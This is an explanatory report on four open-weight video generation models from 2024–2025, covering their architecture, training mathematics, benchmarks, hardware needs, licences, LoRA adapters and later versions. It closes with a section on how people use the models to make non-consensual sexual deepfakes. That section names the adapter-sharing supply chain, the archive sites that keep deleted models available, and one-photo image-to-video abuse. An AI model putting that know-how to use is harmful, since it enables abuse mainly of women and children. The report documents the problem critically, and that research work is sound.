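# Open-weight video generation models, 2024 to 2025: Mochi 1, LTX-Video, HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1

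## The four releases and how the models turn text into video

A text-to-video model is a neural network that produces a short video from a written description. In 2024 the best-known ones, such as those from Runway and Kuaishou, ran only on their owners' servers, and customers used them through a website. Between October 2024 and February 2025, four companies released models that anyone could download and run on their own hardware.

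Genmo, a Silicon Valley start-up, was the first of the four to release a model, with a preview of Mochi 1 on 22 October 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Genmo introduces Mochi 1, an open-source text-to-video generation model* (2024). Mochi 1 has 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Lightricks, an Israeli software company, followed a month later with LTX-Video, which is far smaller, at 1.9 billion parameters. The announcement in Dataconomy's *Lightricks lanceert een open source AI model voor snellere videogeneratie* (2024) is dated 22 November. The Chinese internet company Tencent released HunyuanVideo, which has just over 13 billion parameters, on 3 December 2024, according to Tencent's *HunyuanVideo* (2024) model card.

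Alibaba's Wan 2.1 was the last of the four releases. Its code and weights went online on 25 February 2025, according to the news list in Wan-AI's *Wan2.1* model card, and Alibaba (2025) announced them the next day. Wan 2.1 includes four models. Two generate video from text, one with 1.3 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. The other two generate video from a still image. Both have 14 billion parameters, but they differ in resolution.

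Genmo had advertised Mochi 1 as the largest video model ever openly released. Tencent made the same boast for HunyuanVideo exactly six weeks later.

### Open weights

"Open weights" describes these releases more accurately than "open source", the term the companies mostly used. The developer publishes the trained parameters for download but usually keeps the training data and the full training code private. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mochi* entry lists published weights but no explicit description of the training data, and its *LTX-Video* entry also lacks such a description. Alibaba's researchers wrote much more about how they filtered and captioned their data, but they described its origin only as "internal copyrighted sources and publicly accessible data".

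People who only want to make videos do not need the training data. Once they have downloaded the weights, they can run the model offline, modify it and share copies, and the developer cannot disable it. Genmo also offered Mochi 1 as a peer-to-peer download, which does not depend on any one website staying up.

Kong, Tian and colleagues at Tencent (2024) observed in *HunyuanVideo* that image generation had produced many new algorithms and applications on open platforms, while video generation remained "relatively inactive". They attributed this largely to the lack of a strong open base model for others to build on, which image researchers already had. Open video models such as Mochi 1 existed, but they judged these far behind closed systems such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

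That diagnosis is plausible, but Kong and colleagues did not test it, and it suited a company about to release a base model. The computing power that video models require probably held the field back as well. In *Wan* (2025), Alibaba's Wan Team complained that existing open models were often impractical for people with limited computing power, and the calculations below support this.

### From prompt to clip

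All four models work in roughly the same way. A text encoder, which is a language model, turns the prompt into a sequence of numerical vectors. Mochi 1 allows 256 of these and Wan 512. Tencent and Alibaba recommend having another language model rewrite the prompt before it is encoded. A model does better with prompts that resemble its training captions, which run to a paragraph, whereas people type a few words.

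Next the program generates a block of random numbers with the shape of a latent, the compressed form of video that the model works on. This noise contains nothing of the requested scene yet.

The diffusion transformer, which uses by far the most computation of any component, then turns the noise into a video latent. It cuts the latent into small blocks called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer's attention step, every token draws information from every other token, across the whole frame and the whole length of the clip. Some earlier video models saved computation by handling space and time in separate layers, but Kong and colleagues found that full attention worked better. For each number in the latent, the transformer outputs which way it should move and how fast. The program shifts the numbers slightly in those directions and runs the transformer again on the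 result. Wan and HunyuanVideo typically take about 50 such steps, and Genmo's sample code for Mochi 1 takes 64.

The last part is the VAE (variational autoencoder), a separate network trained beforehand to compress videos into latents and expand latents back into pixels. Generating video from text needs only the decoder, the half that expands latents.

Models of this type follow prompts better with classifier-free guidance. At every step, the transformer runs twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the difference between the two outputs is then exaggerated. This nearly doubles the computation. Kong and colleagues trained a copy of HunyuanVideo to produce the combined output in one pass, which made generation about 1.9 times as fast.

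### What the transformer learns to predict

The training method goes by the name of flow matching, and its mathematics is short. In the notation of the Wan Team, x₁ is the latent of a real clip from the training set and x₀ is a block of random noise of the same shape. Training picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

At t = 0 the mixture is all noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean clip. In between it travels along a straight line, so its velocity is constant:

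vₜ = dxₜ/dt = x₁ − x₀

The transformer u receives the mixture xₜ, the encoded caption c and the time t, and has to output that velocity. The loss, which training pushes down by adjusting the parameters θ, is the squared error averaged over clips, noise samples and times:

L = E ‖u(xₜ, c, t; θ) − vₜ‖²

For example, if one number in the latent has a noise value of −0.5 and a value of 1.5 in the real clip, its target velocity is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × (−0.5) = 0. Moving at velocity 2 for the remaining 0.75 brings it to 1.5, the value in the real clip.

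If the path is straight, why not cover it in one jump? Because during generation there is no real clip at the far end, only the network's guess, and squared error makes the best guess an average. At t = 0 the input is pure noise and gives no hint of which clip to aim for. The best available prediction therefore points at the mean of all training clips that fit the caption, and a single jump would land on that mean, which is a blur. A short step leaves a faint structure in the latent. Fewer clips are compatible with that structure, so the next prediction is more specific. Generation repeats the update

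x ← x + Δt·u(x, c, t)

until t reaches 1. This is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, and Kong and colleagues use it for HunyuanVideo.

The early steps determine most of what appears in the clip, so Kong and colleagues use more of the steps at high noise levels. They replace each evenly spaced noise level t, where 1 means pure noise, with t′ = s·t / (1 + (s − 1)·t). For a 50-step run they set s to 7, so the noise still has a weight of 0.875 halfway through. With fewer than 20 steps they raise s to 17.

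Tencent and Alibaba both began training on low-resolution still images, then added short, low-resolution clips and worked up to 720p. Kong and colleagues give two reasons for starting with images: a network already trained on images learns video faster, and good video is scarce, so images fill gaps in the training data.

Another AI model writes the captions, because the text found alongside videos on the web describes too little of what is in them. The Wan Team collected images of thousands of identities to train its captioning model to recognise celebrities, landmarks and film characters. Such a model can attach real people's names to their faces in the training data.

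### Four designs compared

The models differ mainly in how much the VAE compresses the video and how the text reaches the video tokens. The overall reduction in the table compares the number of values in the raw video, at three colour values per pixel, with the number in the latent.

| Model | VAE compression (width × height × time) | Latent channels | Overall reduction | Text encoder | How text enters the transformer |
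|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mochi 1 | 8 × 8 × 6 | 12 | 96-fold | T5-XXL | Joint attention over text and video tokens, with separate layers for each |
| LTX-Video | 32 × 32 × 8 | 128 | 192-fold | T5-XXL | Cross-attention |
| HunyuanVideo | 8 × 8 × 4 | 16 | 48-fold | A multimodal language model, plus CLIP | Separate text and video streams for 20 blocks, then one joint sequence for 40 |
| Wan 2.1 | 8 × 8 × 4 | 16 | 48-fold | umT5 | Cross-attention |

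The compression figure in the Mochi 1 row differs from Genmo's. The company's model card, *Mochi 1*, gives a 128-fold reduction in video size for the VAE, but the factors it lists work out to 96. Each latent position holds 12 numbers and stands for 8 × 8 × 6 = 384 pixels, or 1,152 colour values. (Compressing time by 8 instead of 6 would give 128.) The Wan Team lists the same factors for Mochi in its comparison of VAEs, so the 128 figure is probably the mistake.

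T5-XXL and umT5 are text-only language models from the same family, but umT5 is multilingual. umT5 has 5.3 billion parameters, four times as many as the smaller Wan transformer it is used with. HunyuanVideo uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to summarize the prompt as a single vector.

In cross-attention, the text vectors stay separate from the video tokens, which draw information from them in a dedicated layer. In joint attention, text and video tokens form one sequence, so each can change the other as they pass through the network. The teams disagree about what works best. *LTX-Video*, by Lightricks' researchers (HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues, 2025), reports that cross-attention beat joint attention in their tests but gives no figures. Kong and colleagues chose a multimodal language model as text encoder because its training on images should align its text vectors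 better with visual content. The Wan Team tested encoders by training a small model on still images and found that umT5 beat two ordinary language models. umT5 and a multimodal model were nearly tied, with image-quality scores of 43.01 and 42.91, where lower is better. On that evidence, the choice of encoder matters little, at least for still images at small scale.

Compression matters a great deal more.

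### Counting tokens

Take a clip of 121 frames at 768 × 512 pixels, about five seconds long. Raw, it contains some 143 million numbers.

LTX-Video's VAE shrinks each side of the frame by a factor of 32, so a 768 × 512 frame becomes a 24 × 16 grid. It also compresses time by a factor of 8, except that the first frame gets its own latent frame. The other 120 frames become 15, for a total of 16 latent frames. LTX-Video treats each grid position in each latent frame as one token, which gives 16 × 24 × 16 = 6,144 tokens.

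HunyuanVideo's VAE shrinks each side of the frame by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, leaving 31 latent frames of 96 × 64. The transformer then groups positions into 2 × 2 patches and treats each patch as one token. This gives a 48 × 32 grid per latent frame, or 31 × 48 × 32 = 47,616 tokens in total. Wan 2.1 uses the same factors and produces the same number of tokens.

HunyuanVideo has 47,616 tokens to process, 7.75 times LTX-Video's 6,144. Attention relates every token to every other, so the computation grows with the square of the token count. In every layer and at every step, HunyuanVideo processes about 2.3 billion pairs, 60 times LTX-Video's 38 million. HunyuanVideo's network also has more layers (60 against 28) and wider ones, which together roughly triple the difference in attention computation.

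For networks of equal size, total running times would differ by less than a factor of sixty, because the rest of the transformer's work grows only in proportion to the token count. Attention takes a larger share of the time as sequences get longer. The Wan Team puts it at up to 95 per cent of training time once a sequence reaches a million tokens. The example clip has far fewer tokens than that, but the count rises quickly with resolution. HunyuanVideo's recommended setting of 129 frames at 1280 × 720 produces 118,800 tokens.

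### Where the lost detail comes from

Lightricks' heavier compression saves computation but loses fine texture, which the decoder then has to generate. Each LTX-Video token represents 8,192 pixels with 128 numbers, while each HunyuanVideo token represents 1,024 pixels with 64. LTX-Video therefore uses only twice as many numbers per token to represent eight times as many pixels.

An ordinary VAE decoder is trained only to reproduce an input, so it is poorly suited to generating detail that the input lacks. HaCohen and colleagues therefore trained their decoder to do part of the denoising. It received latents with noise levels from 0 to 0.2, along with the level itself, and learned to output clean pixels. During generation, the transformer stops just before the end, and the decoder performs the last denoising step while converting the slightly noisy latent to pixels. It can do this only once,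 because its output is pixels and can't be fed back in as a latent. The advantage is that the final step takes place in pixel space, where fine detail can exist. Meta's Movie Gen, a closed system, gets its detail from a second, 7-billion-parameter network that enlarges the finished video, which takes extra time.

HaCohen and colleagues compared clips decoded from latents with a remaining noise level of 0.05 against clips decoded from fully denoised latents. They report that viewers strongly preferred the clips decoded from noisy latents, most clearly in scenes with fast motion, but the study was internal and they give no numbers. The Wan Team tried a loosely related idea, training a VAE with a diffusion loss instead of the usual reconstruction loss, and got slightly worse images. That result is weak evidence against Lightricks's method because Wan's VAE compresses video only a quarter as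 much, so its decoder has much less detail to fill in.

### Starting from a still image

Image-to-video generation works the same way, except that the user supplies a picture as the first frame and a prompt describing what should happen next. All three teams that describe such a version rely on their VAEs compressing the first frame on its own, which lets a single picture become the first slice of a video latent.

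LTX-Video needs no additional parts to animate a picture. Normally every token in the latent has the same noise level at a given step. HaCohen and colleagues let the level vary from token to token, and during training they sometimes left the first frame almost clean while the rest was noisy. The network learned to generate the other frames to follow from the clean tokens. To animate a picture, the program puts its latent in the first position, labels those tokens as nearly free of noise, and fills the remaining positions with random numbers.

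Kong and colleagues do much the same for HunyuanVideo, replacing the first frame's latent with the image's latent and setting its noise level to zero. They also pass the image through the multimodal language model, so the transformer receives information about its contents along with the image itself. The December 2024 release did not support image-to-video, which Tencent listed in its release plan as a separate model.

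Alibaba's version changes the transformer's input. The program pads the picture with blank frames to the length of the clip and compresses the result with the VAE. It then stacks this latent with the noisy one and a mask that has a 1 for the frame to keep and 0 for the frames to generate. Each latent position has 36 channels instead of 16, with 16 for the noise, 16 for the picture and 4 for the mask. A CLIP image encoder adds a general description of the scene through a separate cross-attention layer. Marking both the first and last frames in the mask produces a transition between two pictures, and marking several opening frames continues an existing video. The Wan Team trained one network on all of these tasks before tuning it for each.

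Genmo's card for Mochi 1 describes text-to-video only.

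## What the models could do, and what users were allowed to do with them

Tencent, Lightricks and Alibaba each tested its own model against competitors, and each model came first in its own company's test. The tests date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the closed systems in them are now old versions.

Kong and colleagues compared HunyuanVideo with five closed models: Runway's Gen-3 alpha, Luma 1.6 and three unnamed Chinese systems. They ran each of 1,533 prompts only once, so that nobody could pick the best of several clips. Sixty professional evaluators judged the clips on how well they matched the prompt, motion quality and visual quality. HunyuanVideo scored 41.3% overall, against 37.7% for the best Chinese rival and 27.4% for Gen-3. It led on motion, with 66.5% to Gen-3's 54.7%, but ranked fourth of six on visual quality, with 95.7% to Gen-3's 97.5%.

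Kong and colleagues do not define the overall score. For every model it is slightly above the product of the other three scores (for HunyuanVideo, 0.618 × 0.665 × 0.957 = 0.393), as would be expected if it is the share of clips that passed all three criteria. In that case visual quality hardly affected the ranking, because every model scored between 94% and 98% on it. If each clip received one verdict, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3.5 points between two equally good models. HunyuanVideo leads Runway by far more than that, but leads its best Chinese competitor by only 3.6 points.

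HaCohen and colleagues at Lightricks tested LTX-Video against easier opponents, three open models of about its own size: Open-Sora Plan, PyramidFlow and the 2-billion-parameter version of CogVideoX. Twenty participants watched pairs of five-second clips without knowing which model had made them, and chose the one they preferred. LTX-Video won 85% of its text-to-video comparisons and 91% of its image-to-video comparisons, while the runners-up won 51% and 47%. The panel was small, but when HaCohen and colleagues split it into two groups of ten, the win rates differed by less than 2%. The result is informative about small models, but it doesn't show how LTX-Video compares with HunyuanVideo or Wan.

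The Wan Team built its own benchmark, Wan-Bench, in which software does most of the judging. It scores 1,035 clips per model on 14 measures, such as smoothness, camera control and physical plausibility. Several scores come from Qwen2-VL, Alibaba's own model for answering questions about images and video. The team weighted the measures by how closely they tracked people's preferences in more than 5,000 comparisons it collected between pairs of clips. The larger Wan model scored 0.724, Sora 0.700, the smaller Wan 0.689, HunyuanVideo 0.673 and Mochi 1 0.639. Mochi 1 came last overall but first on camera control, and the larger Wan, despite its high total, had the lowest score of the seven models for artistic styles.

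Alibaba also asked people to compare Wan with four closed rivals, but it is unclear who won. More than 20 annotators made about 5,600 comparisons. The Wan Team captioned the table of results "Win rate gap", which suggests wins minus losses, but the table's footnote describes the same figures as the share of comparisons that Wan won. The overall figures are 44.0%, 44.0% and 48.9% against three unnamed Chinese models and 67.6% against Runway. Wan beat all four easily if these are gaps, but if they are shares, it lost overall to all three Chinese models unless ties made up the difference.

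The caption is probably right, because according to the accompanying text Wan excelled on every dimension, and on the other reading it won only 9.7% of the motion comparisons against one rival. Still, the result is weak evidence because it depends on guessing what a column means.

VBench, a widely used public benchmark with 16 dimensions, is a partial check on these results. The Wan Team reports scores of 86.22% for the larger Wan model, 84.28% for Sora and 83.24% for HunyuanVideo, the same order as on Wan-Bench. None of the comparisons includes Veo 2, which Google had released in December 2024. By February 2025, the best open model seems to have been about as good as many of the closed services that people were paying for, at least on clips of five seconds or so.

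### Memory and speed

To run a model at home, a user has to fit it into the memory of a graphics card, and consumer cards at the time mostly had between 8 and 24 GB. At two bytes per parameter, the usual precision, HunyuanVideo's 13 billion parameters take up 26 GB, and processing the tokens takes more memory. Tencent's model card lists a minimum of 60 GB for a 129-frame clip at 720p. According to Genmo, fine-tuning Mochi 1 takes one 80 GB card, which means a data-centre GPU.

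The Wan Team measured the smaller Wan model's graphics memory use at 8.19 GB. That figure must leave out the text encoder, whose 5.3 billion parameters would fill more than 10 GB at the same precision. The program can run the encoder on the CPU, leaving the graphics card free for the transformer. According to Alibaba's model card, the model takes about four minutes to generate a five-second 480p clip on an RTX 4090, then one of the fastest consumer graphics cards.

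LTX-Video is much faster, as its low token count would suggest. HaCohen and colleagues generated a five-second clip at 768 × 512 in two seconds on an H100, a data-centre GPU. They used 20 steps for that measurement but 40 for the clips in their quality survey, so the clips that the raters liked so much probably took closer to four seconds each, which is still faster than playback.

Users have several ways to fit a large model into a graphics card's memory. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. At 8 bits, HunyuanVideo's parameters take up 13 GB instead of 26 GB. Offloading keeps parts of the model in ordinary memory and moves them to the graphics card only when the program needs them, which saves memory on the card but slows generation. Tiling helps with the VAE, which can run out of memory when it decodes a long, high-resolution clip all at once. The program cuts the latent into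 overlapping tiles, decodes them one by one and blends the overlaps. Kong and colleagues found that this left visible artifacts, so they trained HunyuanVideo's VAE further with tiling switched on and off at random.

Other methods save time. Successive steps repeat much of the same work, so with caching the program computes attention only every few steps and reuses the stored result in between. It does something similar with the second, promptless pass that guidance requires. The Wan Team reports that caching made the larger Wan model 1.62 times as fast, and that 8-bit attention sped it up by a further factor of about 1.27. These results come from data-centre hardware, and the gains on a home computer may differ.

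### The licences

The four companies gave users very different rights.

| Release | Licence | Who may use it | Rules on conduct | Sanctions in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mochi 1, Wan 2.1 | Apache 2.0 | Anyone, for any purpose | None | Users who sue over patents lose their patent licence |
| HunyuanVideo | Tencent Hunyuan Community License | Anyone outside the EU, the UK and South Korea; the largest companies need permission | 20 prohibited uses | Tencent may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model |
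| LTX-Video 0.9, November 2024 | RAIL-M | Academic and research users | 16 prohibited uses | Lightricks may restrict use "remotely or otherwise" |
| LTX-Video 0.9.6 distilled, April 2025 | LTXV Open Weights License | Anyone, but companies with revenue of $10 million or more need a paid licence for commercial use | 16 prohibited uses | As above, plus damages of twice the unpaid fees |

Tencent (2024) reprints Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, in the notice that accompanies HunyuanVideo, because the release includes other people's code under those terms. The licence grants a perpetual, irrevocable right to copy, modify and sell the work. Anyone who passes the work on must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. Alibaba's model card for Wan adds a ban on sharing content that is illegal or harms people, which is not in Apache 2.0.

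Tencent wrote its own licence for HunyuanVideo. Tencent (2025) reproduces it in full in the notice for a later model. The licence excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, where people may not use the model or even display its clips. A company whose products had more than 100 million monthly users when the model came out must ask for separate permission, but a company that passes that limit later need not. Nobody may use the model or its clips to improve a competing AI model. The acceptable-use policy prohibits harming minors, harassment and impersonating people without their consent, and requires users to conspicuously label any machine-generated content they post in public.

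The territorial clause confused people who tried to follow it. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on the forum of the video tool ComfyUI, Arunderan asked whether someone living in the EU could use the model at all, or put its clips on YouTube. The poster had heard a rumour that one video maker had taken down a HunyuanVideo clip because of the licence.

Lightricks changed its terms repeatedly. Lightricks' *RAIL-M License* (2024) allowed only academic and research use. Lightricks' *Open RAIL-M License* (2025), dated 5 March, accompanied version 0.9.5, and fal, a company that hosts models for developers, advertised the change as opening LTX-Video to commercial work. Six weeks later, Lightricks' *LTXV Open Weights License* (2025) introduced the $10 million revenue threshold. Companies above the threshold were "eligible to obtain" a paid licence, although using the model commercially without one was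 a breach. Lightricks (2026) changed the wording to "required" in the licence for LTX-2, the next generation.

The revenue threshold is easier to apply to a start-up than to other organisations. Lightricks' *LTX 2 Open Weights License 0.X* counts the revenue of subsidiaries and affiliates together, so a large company cannot avoid the fee by setting up a small one. In *Clarification on LTX-2 Community License applicability to a public university*, a researcher at a Japanese public university asked whether the rule applied to a project that would run entirely on local machines.

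Both Lightricks' first licence and Tencent's prohibit impersonation without consent, and Lightricks names deepfakes as an example. Neither mentions sexual content as such.

### What a licensor can enforce

People can run the weights offline, where the developer cannot see what they do, so some terms are much easier to enforce than others.

The commercial terms are the easiest to enforce. A company that builds a product on LTX-Video can be identified and has money to pay a claim, and its competitors or former employees may report a violation. The doubled fees in Lightricks' 2025 licence let it claim a sum without proving its losses. Redistribution terms can also be enforced to some extent, because licensors can find modified models that have been published. Tencent and Lightricks both require people who pass on a model to pass on the restrictions too, and a licensor can ask a distribution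 platform to remove copies that violate them.

Licence rules on conduct are hard to enforce against a private person who generates clips at home and shares them anonymously. Tencent can terminate that person's licence, which obliges them to delete the model, but it cannot check that they have done so. Lightricks has the right to restrict use remotely, but cannot do this to an offline copy. Misusing Mochi 1 or Wan breaches no term of their Apache 2.0 licence, so Genmo and Alibaba would have to leave any legal action to prosecutors and victims.

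It is also uncertain whether copyright protects model weights at all, since an automated process produces them. Tencent and Lightricks both state that anyone who uses the model accepts the agreement, which would let them rely on contract law instead. Tencent would still have to identify the user and sue in Hong Kong. Lightricks has since made users a little easier to identify by requiring them to log in and share their contact details before downloading LTX-2.5 from Hugging Face.

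### Adapters and the people who make them

Most hobbyists who customize these models train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter rather than retraining the model itself. The adapter is a small file of extra weights that the program adds to the original ones.

A transformer consists largely of big tables of numbers called matrices. HunyuanVideo's internal vectors have 3,072 entries, so a matrix W that turns one such vector into another has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9.4 million weights. Full fine-tuning would adjust every one of them. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

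W′ = W + s·B·A

With a rank of 32, A has 32 rows and 3,072 columns, and B has 3,072 rows and 32 columns. Together they contain 2 × 32 × 3,072 = 196,608 weights, about 2% of the number in W. The product B·A has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. It can change the model's behaviour in only 32 independent directions per matrix, but that is usually enough for a new drawing style or character. The factor s sets the strength of the adapter, and setting it to zero restores the original model.

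LoRA saves more memory during training than the adapter's file size suggests. Training normally stores a gradient and usually two running averages for every weight it adjusts. With LoRA, only the adapter's weights need these extra values. The full model still has to be in memory, but it can be compressed. An adapter for a model of HunyuanVideo's size takes up at most a few hundred megabytes, compared with 26 GB for the model, so people can easily collect and share dozens of them. They can also combine several, such as one for a watercolour style and one for a slow camera move.

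Much of this activity runs through ComfyUI, a free program in which users connect boxes representing a model's components, such as the text encoder and the transformer, and share the resulting diagrams. Developers now design their releases around it. Lightricks' *LTX-2.5* model card lists separate files for each component, arranged to suit ComfyUI, and some of the compressed versions work only there. The company had already published training code with LTX-2, according to GamesBeat's *Lightricks open sources LTX-2 AI audio and video generation model*. In Lightricks' own testing, most adapters trained for LTX-2.3 also ran on LTX-2.5 without changes.

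Researchers also build on the weights, often with more intensive methods than LoRA. Kong and colleagues retrained all of HunyuanVideo's parameters to animate characters, using a skeleton taken from one video to control a figure's body in another. They also tuned an image-to-video version on two million portrait clips to improve how people move. In *Taking Trainium3 to the Track*, Corvoysier (2026), at Hugging Face, describes adapting LTX-2.5 to Amazon's Trainium3 chips in the last five days of a month's access to the machine. This would hardly be possible for an outsider if the model were available only through a website. Using half the machine, he generated ten seconds of video with sound in 22 to 23 seconds.

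A user can apply any of these methods to a real person's face in the same way as to a painting style, and needs only a folder of pictures to start.

### Successors

Genmo announced a 720p version, Mochi 1 HD, for the end of 2024 but had not released it by then. Tencent released HunyuanVideo 1.5 in November 2025. The European Open Source AI Index lists HunyuanVideo's weights as available under Tencent's community licence and found no sources for the training data.

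Alibaba published the weights of Wan 2.2 in July 2025, but two months later it launched Wan 2.5 only as a hosted service.

Lightricks followed the original LTX-Video with a 13-billion-parameter version in 2025, and then with LTX-2, which generates sound along with the picture. LTX-2.5 came out on 11 August 2026, according to DataNorth's *LTX releases LTX-2.5*. By then LTX was a separate company, as Globes' *Lightricks spinoff uses video to train robots* (2026) reported. The new model has 22 billion parameters, more than eleven times as many as the first LTX-Video. It can generate several connected shots in one pass while keeping the same characters, voices and setting. The release includes a checkpoint from before the final tuning, for people who want to train it on their own material. Lightricks also offers 8-bit and 4-bit versions for smaller graphics cards. The licence is still free for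 users with less than $10 million in revenue, but passing on a fine-tuned version may now require payment.

It is harder to tell how open models compare with the best closed ones in late 2026. The Chinese company Sand.ai presented MAGI-2 in November. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, placed it above the closed model Seedance 2.5 for image-to-video generation, according to ifanr's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026). MAGI-2 generates 30-second clips, six times as long as those in the 2024 tests, and costs half a yuan per second at 1080p. However, the ranking covers only one task, and MAGI-2 remains closed until Sand.ai releases the weights, which it was still only planning to do when ifanr tried the model.

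## How the models came to be used for sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is fabricated sexual imagery of a real person. It counts as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) when someone makes or shares it without that person's consent. From about 2017, people used face-swapping software to put celebrities into pornographic videos, which took technical skill and plenty of footage of the victim. Making sexual deepfakes became much easier after August 2022, when Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion. Hobbyists trained it further on sexual images and wrote software that made it easy to use. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that video models are now following the same pattern.

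### From developer to user

The supply chain they describe begins with a few developers, who upload weights to platforms such as Hugging Face. Hobbyists download a model, train adapters that teach it sexual content or a particular person's likeness, and share them, most often on Civitai. Other hobbyists modify the adapters and upload the results. The model's developer plays no part in this cycle and may not know about it. Most of the material on these platforms has other purposes. By Civitai's own count, its users trained 446,000 adapters of all kinds on the site in 2024.

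Some people run the models on their own computers, while others pay for an app that needs only a photograph. Stephen Casper told Wired, in a remark reproduced by MIT News, that such an app is often "just an open-source model" underneath.

Some people also make sexual deepfakes for others for free. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts made between 27 January and 8 March 2026 on an anonymous forum where people upload a photograph and ask others to turn it into sexual imagery. They counted 16,876 requests and matched 23% of them to a response. Sixty-one users who posted under a name supplied about a fifth of the 24,105 sexual deepfakes in the collection, and one of them supplied 780. Some used their free posts to attract paying customers, and 17 of the 61 also gave others technical advice.

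Deleting a model from a platform often fails to remove it from circulation. Forum members shared links to 1,451 sexual models and adapters, nearly all of them on a single archive site. Sixty-three percent of the archive's models had been deleted from Hugging Face or Civitai at least once, but people could still download them.

### Why one photograph became enough

Training an adapter on a person's likeness requires about 20 clear photographs. Many private people have that many online, so they are at risk too. However, nearly all the likeness adapters that circulate publicly are of celebrities. Cui and colleagues found 864 sexual adapters of specific people, 98.6% of which depicted famous women.

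Image-to-video generation needs only one picture of the victim and no training on that person, because the model generates the movement and whatever the picture does not show. Adapting the model to sexual content takes skill, but once one person has done it, others can use the adapted model against anyone.

The forum data fit this explanation. Private individuals appeared in 60% of the videos, compared with 53% of the still images, and were the subject of three-quarters of the requests. Cui and colleagues contrast their overall figure of 56% with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that abuse has shifted from celebrities to ordinary people. Some of that contrast arises because one of the earlier studies covered a marketplace that allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, while this forum had no such rule. The split between celebrities and private individuals also depends on an AI classifier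 that correctly classified 88 of 100 test images. The true share of private victims could therefore be several points higher or lower, but it is clearly far above 5% on this forum.

### The victims

Most victims are women and girls. Kamachee and colleagues list psychological, financial and reputational harm among the consequences. Some perpetrators intend to humiliate their victims. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who has been a target, wrote that the aim is to "humiliate, shame, and objectify women", as Indicator reported.

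Some of the forum's producers preferred requests that included the victim's name and her relationship to the person asking. These details tie the imagery to her identity and can make it easier for people she knows to find. But she may never learn it exists, because imagery of private people rarely left the thread where it first appeared. Counts based on victims' complaints therefore miss many cases.

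Children are among those who complain, and the perpetrators are often minors too. In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the child believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These figures include images altered with ordinary editing software, so they are not a count of AI deepfakes alone.

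### The first weeks of Wan 2.1

404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* reported that HunyuanVideo already had a following among people who make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) by February 2025, less than three months after its release. When Wan 2.1 came out that month, hobbyists adopted it for pornography within about 24 hours. They soon shared dozens of short clips, and people downloaded each of two sexual versions of the model hundreds of times.

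The 24-hour figure refers to pornography in general, which need not show a real person. That report has less evidence about NCII. Members of a channel devoted to NCII were enthusiastic about Wan, and one passed on a pornographic clip made with the model. At the time, Civitai allowed both adapters of real people and pornographic adapters, but banned non-consensual pornography. It could not stop people from downloading both kinds of adapter and using them together elsewhere.

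People also made sexual deepfakes with commercial services, which were at first a larger source than open models. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* found that most of the non-consensual videos it examined came from commercial services, whose owners could have blocked the requests. Open models required more skill but had attracted a large community of hobbyists who wrote guides and tools for them.

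### Counting sexual and other uses

Kamachee and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to compare open video models. They selected the ten general-purpose model families from 2024 or later that had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face as of 8 October 2025. They then searched more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups for places where they could count sexual and other content separately. Few allowed this, and they settled on six Reddit forums (three general and three sexual), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models.

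For each family they calculated a ratio:

R = share of sexual hits ÷ share of other hits

Both shares are percentages of the total for all the families counted. On Reddit, Wan accounts for 40.08% of the hits in the sexual forums and 15.79% of those in the general ones, so R = 40.08 / 15.79 = 2.54. A model equally prominent in both has a ratio of 1. The table gives each ratio, followed in brackets by the sexual and general shares, in that order. It includes Stable Video Diffusion, an older model from Stability AI, for comparison.

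| Model | Reddit search hits | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 (40.08 / 15.79) | 1.50 (61.96 / 41.20) | 1.04 (94.08 / 90.62) |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 (6.04 / 8.66) | 0.67 (15.85 / 23.67) | 1.48 (4.89 / 3.29) |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 (0.45 / 10.88) | 2.33 (5.85 / 2.51) | 0.17 (1.01 / 6.05) |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 (0.23 / 4.37) | 0.05 (0.70 / 13.60) | No figure |
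| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 (45.51 / 23.95) | 0.89 (7.81 / 8.80) | No figure |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video disproportionately for sexual content. Their figures support this well only for Wan, the one model with a ratio above 1 on every measure. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each exceed 1 on only one of the three measures, and it is a different measure for each. LTX-Video has more than its share of the sexual models but hardly any of the sexual videos, perhaps because people made adapters for it that few others used.

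Wan's ratio of 1.04 for videos could not have been much higher, because Wan already has 90.62% of the non-sexual videos. Even if it had every sexual video as well, the ratio would be only 1.10. Wan has about 10 non-sexual videos for each one from the other three models with video figures combined, and about 16 sexual videos for each one of theirs. This difference is modest, so Wan's large share of sexual videos on Civitai is mainly due to its large share of all videos there.

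The paper's table gives Wan's ratio on Reddit as 2.54, but a footnote gives it as 1.39. The size of the Reddit effect is uncertain, though both ratios are above 1.

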